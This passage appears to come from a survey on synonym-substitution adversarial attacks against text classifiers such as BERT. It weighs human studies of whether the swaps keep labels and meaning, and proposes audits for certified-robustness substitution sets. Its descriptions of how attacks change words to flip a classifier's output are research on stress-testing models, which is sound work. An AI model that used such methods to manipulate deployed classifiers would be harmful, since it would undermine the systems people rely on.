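The later version of the genetic attack is Jia and colleagues', as implemented in TextAttack. Its 4.6-point drop from the unaltered texts is not statistically significant, but with only about 210 answers per attack, the true drop could be between zero and almost 10 points. Changing more words lowered the ratings for meaning but had no measurable effect on the labels people gave. That is mildly reassuring for larger budgets, but no text had more than 40% of its words changed, and the genetic attack changed at most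 20%.

The table can also be used to correct the BAE result on SST-2. If people would still give the original label to 55.4% of BAE's altered sentences, its real successes fall from 64.4% to about 36% of all sentences. The same correction lowers the genetic attack's successes from 23.0% to about 19%. Both estimates are rough because the texts and classifiers differ, and the BAE estimate is on the high side because guessing between two labels would already give 50%. Missing synonyms probably explain part of the remaining gap, but these data aren't enough to determine how much.

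Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether single swaps from Jia and colleagues' list keep the label. They took 100 sentences from SST-2, changed one word in each, and had three people label both versions. The majority label stayed the same in 85% of cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 91%. It stayed the same in 71% of cases when they first altered other words in the sentence with a masked language model.

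For each sentence, the researchers chose the listed pair whose two words received the most different scores from the classifier, such as "bad" and "unhealthy", so these swaps were not typical. Some of the changed labels may also be due to careless reading. Still, a certificate has to cover the worst swaps on the list, and these results suggest that b could be well above zero even with one change per sentence.

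### Human judgements of meaning

The ratings for meaning are much less favorable. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the similarity of the original and altered reviews on a scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small, but 2.23 is close to the midpoint of 2.5.

Similarity ratings may overstate how well substitutes keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, whatever the remaining words do to the meaning. They highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for every combination of attack and dataset. The original genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28,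 both below the 4 ("agree") that they propose as a minimum.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite order, with the genetic attack ahead of TextFooler. They used the later version of the genetic attack, and its ban on repeated swaps may have helped. Their texts were also shorter, so the comparison is imperfect.

The harshest figure comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT by TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE did not preserve meaning. This is a calculation from judgements of single swaps; nobody rated the complete altered texts. The procedure was:

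1. Run the attacks on news items from AG News and business reviews from Yelp.
2. For each attack, show people 100 swaps within a passage of 11 words, with the changed word highlighted. Five people rate each swap from 1 to 7. (Ten people also rated 100 word pairs per attack without context.)
3. Count a swap as valid if its average rating is at least 5, which means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved.
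4. Count an attack as valid only if all its swaps are valid, and estimate the share of valid attacks from the number of words each attack changed.

In context, people accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the last step gives

share of valid attacks = Σ p(i) qⁱ

A TextFooler attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it makes one change and a 1.4% chance if it makes three. The average over all its successful attacks is about 4%, compared with about 1% for BAE.

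The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But the estimate can also be too low if q varies between texts. Suppose q is 48% in half of the texts and zero in the rest. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of attacks with two changes are valid, twice the 5.8% the formula gives. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but with so few acceptable swaps, most attacks with several changes must contain at least one unacceptable swap.

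The two studies measured different things, so 92.3% of responses can match the original label even though almost no attack preserves the meaning. Morris, Hauser, Dyrmishi and their colleagues all found that readers generally do not think the altered texts mean the same as the originals. For the attacks that both tested, Hauser and Dyrmishi also agree that counter-fitted vectors give better substitutes than masked language models.

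Dictionary evidence also suggests that few counter-fitted neighbours are synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and looked up their 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours in WordNet. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the text, 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, and 1.55 were related forms of the same word. None were antonyms, and the remaining 27 or so had none of these relations.

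That overstates the problem for the usual lists of eight, since the nearest neighbours are probably better than the next 22. WordNet may also lack some words that a reader would accept. But even if all the right-sense synonyms were among the first eight, they would average only 0.22 per word, so most words would have none.

### What stricter limits achieve

Morris and colleagues used people's ratings to choose new limits for TextFooler: a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two words and at least 0.98 between the two texts. The cosine between texts comes from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. They also added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Most of the fall came from the word limit, since removing that limit alone raised the success rate to 87.1%.

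Hauser and colleagues object that these limits also exclude many swaps that people accepted. They tried several looser combinations without settling on one. They also corrected a flaw in TextFooler, which compares each altered text with the previous version instead of the original and so lets the meaning drift. With a word limit of 0.8 and a sentence limit of 0.90, the attack succeeded on 7.5% of AG News texts and 11.1% of Yelp reviews, compared with 85.0% and 90.5% for the original attack.

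The higher ratings for meaning are better evidence that the excluded swaps were bad than the lower success rate is, because any smaller set can lower the success rate. For certification, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 would be stricter than either reading of the usual distance threshold of 0.5.

No cosine limit will remove every kind of bad substitute, though. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

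| Words to separate from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A stricter limit removes antonyms and unrelated words, but it keeps many words with the wrong sense and favours inflected forms over true synonyms. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses doesn't solve these problems either, because swapping in antonyms lowered its similarity score about as much as swapping in synonyms did.

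Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool, the checker that Morris and colleagues used, detected an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues list no new grammatical errors after their changes, but that only means LanguageTool found none.

### Altered sentences from a filtered set

The appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper shows what gets through in practice. All of these swaps had passed both the neighbour rule and the language-model filter:

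| Original | Altered | Why the swap got through |
|---|---|---|
| "I thought it was incredible" | "I figured it was unthinkable" | One vector covers both senses of "incredible", and the new phrase is fluent |
| "shot on a small budget" | "murdered on a tiny budget" | One vector covers both senses of "shot", and the filter's threshold is loose |
| "count how times" | "count how period" | The original has a word missing, so the filter is lenient |
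| "get past the stink" | "get past the scent" | The words differ in tone, which neither step measures |
| "You have to see this movie" | "You have to admire this movie" | The words are only loosely related, but both fit the sentence |
| "rarely funny" | "rarely hilarious" | The words differ in strength, which neither step measures |

The neighbour list causes the error in nearly every row. A better language model might reject "murdered on a tiny budget", but "scent" and "hilarious" are fluent in context.

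Most of these reviews still keep their label. The one with "unthinkable" and "period" still contains the phrase "one of my favourite movies". The worrying swaps are those that move the text towards the other label, such as "admire" in a one-star review. TextFooler's looser limit allows swaps that can change the label outright, as when "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals" in an example from Morris and colleagues.

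Some failures that attacks find are clearly classifier errors, not the result of bad substitutes. In the same appendix, the robustly trained CNN changed its label for one review when "hideous" became "ghastly", and for another when "beautiful" became "marvelous".

### When keeping the label is enough

Defenders of these sets can reply that a certificate only requires the label to stay the same. "The film was great" and "The film was hilarious" differ in meaning, but both are positive. The human studies support this for sentiment, at least when the substitutes come from counter-fitted vectors and only a limited share of the words change.

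Substitutes need to preserve even less of the meaning when the task is sorting news by topic. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, show the A2T attack changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a report about space tourism. They also found attacks replacing "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. Neither change should affect the topic, although both make the report false.

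In the inference task, the same swaps would often change the correct label. The classifier decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If both sentences give the day as Wednesday, changing it to Thursday in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction.

Subtler changes matter too. When a substitute makes the hypothesis more general or more specific, the label can change as follows:

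| Correct label | More general hypothesis | More specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Stays the same | May become neutral or contradiction |
| Contradiction | May become neutral or entailment | Stays the same |
| Neutral | May become entailment | May become contradiction |

In natural language inference, the premise "A man plays a guitar" entails the hypothesis "A man plays an instrument" but contradicts "A man plays only a piano". Making a word in the hypothesis more general usually makes the whole hypothesis more general, but with a negation such as "no" it can make the hypothesis more specific. Only a substitute that leaves the hypothesis equally specific is safe for all three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so keeping the label requires something close to true synonymy.

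In a borderline example from Alzantot and colleagues, the premise describes a runner who "strives for the finish line", and the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis. Most readers would probably still accept the entailment, because a finish line suggests a race. If the premise had described someone jogging in a park, "racer" would no longer follow. Whether the swap keeps the label therefore depends on the premise, which neither the neighbour rule nor the filter takes into account.

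Nobody labeled altered inference pairs in the human studies described here. Alzantot and colleagues, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, and Dyrmishi and colleagues tested labels only for sentiment, and Morris and colleagues collected no human ratings for their inference datasets. The certified accuracy of 72.7% that Jia and colleagues report on SNLI therefore relies on the assumption that substitutions keep the correct label, which these studies did not test. If more than 27.3% of the hypotheses have a version with a different correct label, some of the certificates guarantee a wrong answer for an altered version.

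A builder working on inference should at least exclude names, numbers and dates. Singh and colleagues suggest preventing such swaps with software that recognises names. The remaining word pairs need checking to make sure neither word is more specific than the other.

### Auditing a set

An audit should measure both kinds of error on the finished sets S(x,i), after all filtering. It needs several samples, because a set can consist mostly of good single swaps and still contain many bad combinations:

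1. **Single swaps.** Draw test texts at random, then choose one changeable position and one substitute in each. This counts common words more often than rare ones, as the certificate does.
2. **Full combinations.** In other texts, choose a word at random from S(x,i) at every position. With four substitutes per word, this changes about 80% of the changeable words. If the certificate has a budget, draw from the texts within it.
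3. **Deliberate attempts.** Show people a text with its substitution lists and ask them to build a version with a different correct label. Have other readers label the result without seeing the original.
4. **Label.** Ask one group of readers to label the altered texts from the first two samples, mixed with unaltered texts for comparison. Nobody should see two versions of the same text.
5. **Meaning.** Show a different group the original and altered texts together, highlight the changes, and ask whether they preserve the meaning.

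The audit includes deliberate searches for the worst members of the set because random sampling will usually miss them. The share of texts for which a search succeeds is a lower estimate of b.

Each text needs several judges because judges often disagree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten judges, on average, chose the most common of the five answers. The instructions also need testing. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many people agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an explanation and included obvious pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", to identify unreliable judges.

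The report should give every rate with a confidence interval. If 12 of 400 single swaps change the label, the rate is 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2% by Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. This assumes one swap per text. Swaps from the same text are not independent, so using several per text would require a wider interval.

A low error rate per swap does not show that b is low. If none of 300 swaps changes the label, the true rate of label changes could still be about 1%. A review with 33 changeable words and eight substitutes for each has 264 possible swaps. At a rate of 1%, and if the swaps were independent, 93% of such reviews would contain at least one bad swap.

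Large language models can judge far more swaps than people can, but the builder has to measure their errors on a sample that people have also judged. Suppose the model flags a share f of all swaps as bad, including a share d of the truly bad ones and a share e of the good ones. The corrected rate of bad swaps is

(f − e) / (d − e)

If the model flags 12% of all swaps, including 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, the corrected estimate is that about 9.3% of swaps are bad. The 80% and 5% rates may be different for single swaps and full combinations, so each needs its own human-labeled sample. A model that helped write the lists is a poor choice of judge, since it may repeat its own mistakes.

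To find missing synonyms, the builder can mark random words in unaltered texts and ask people to write substitutes that keep the meaning. The share of their suggestions that appear in S(x,i) measures the set's coverage. The builder can also record whether each missing word was absent from the vocabulary, excluded by the distance threshold or the cap of eight, or rejected by the language model. A published audit should report coverage alongside the rate of bad swaps, because a builder can lower that rate by deleting words, including good ones.
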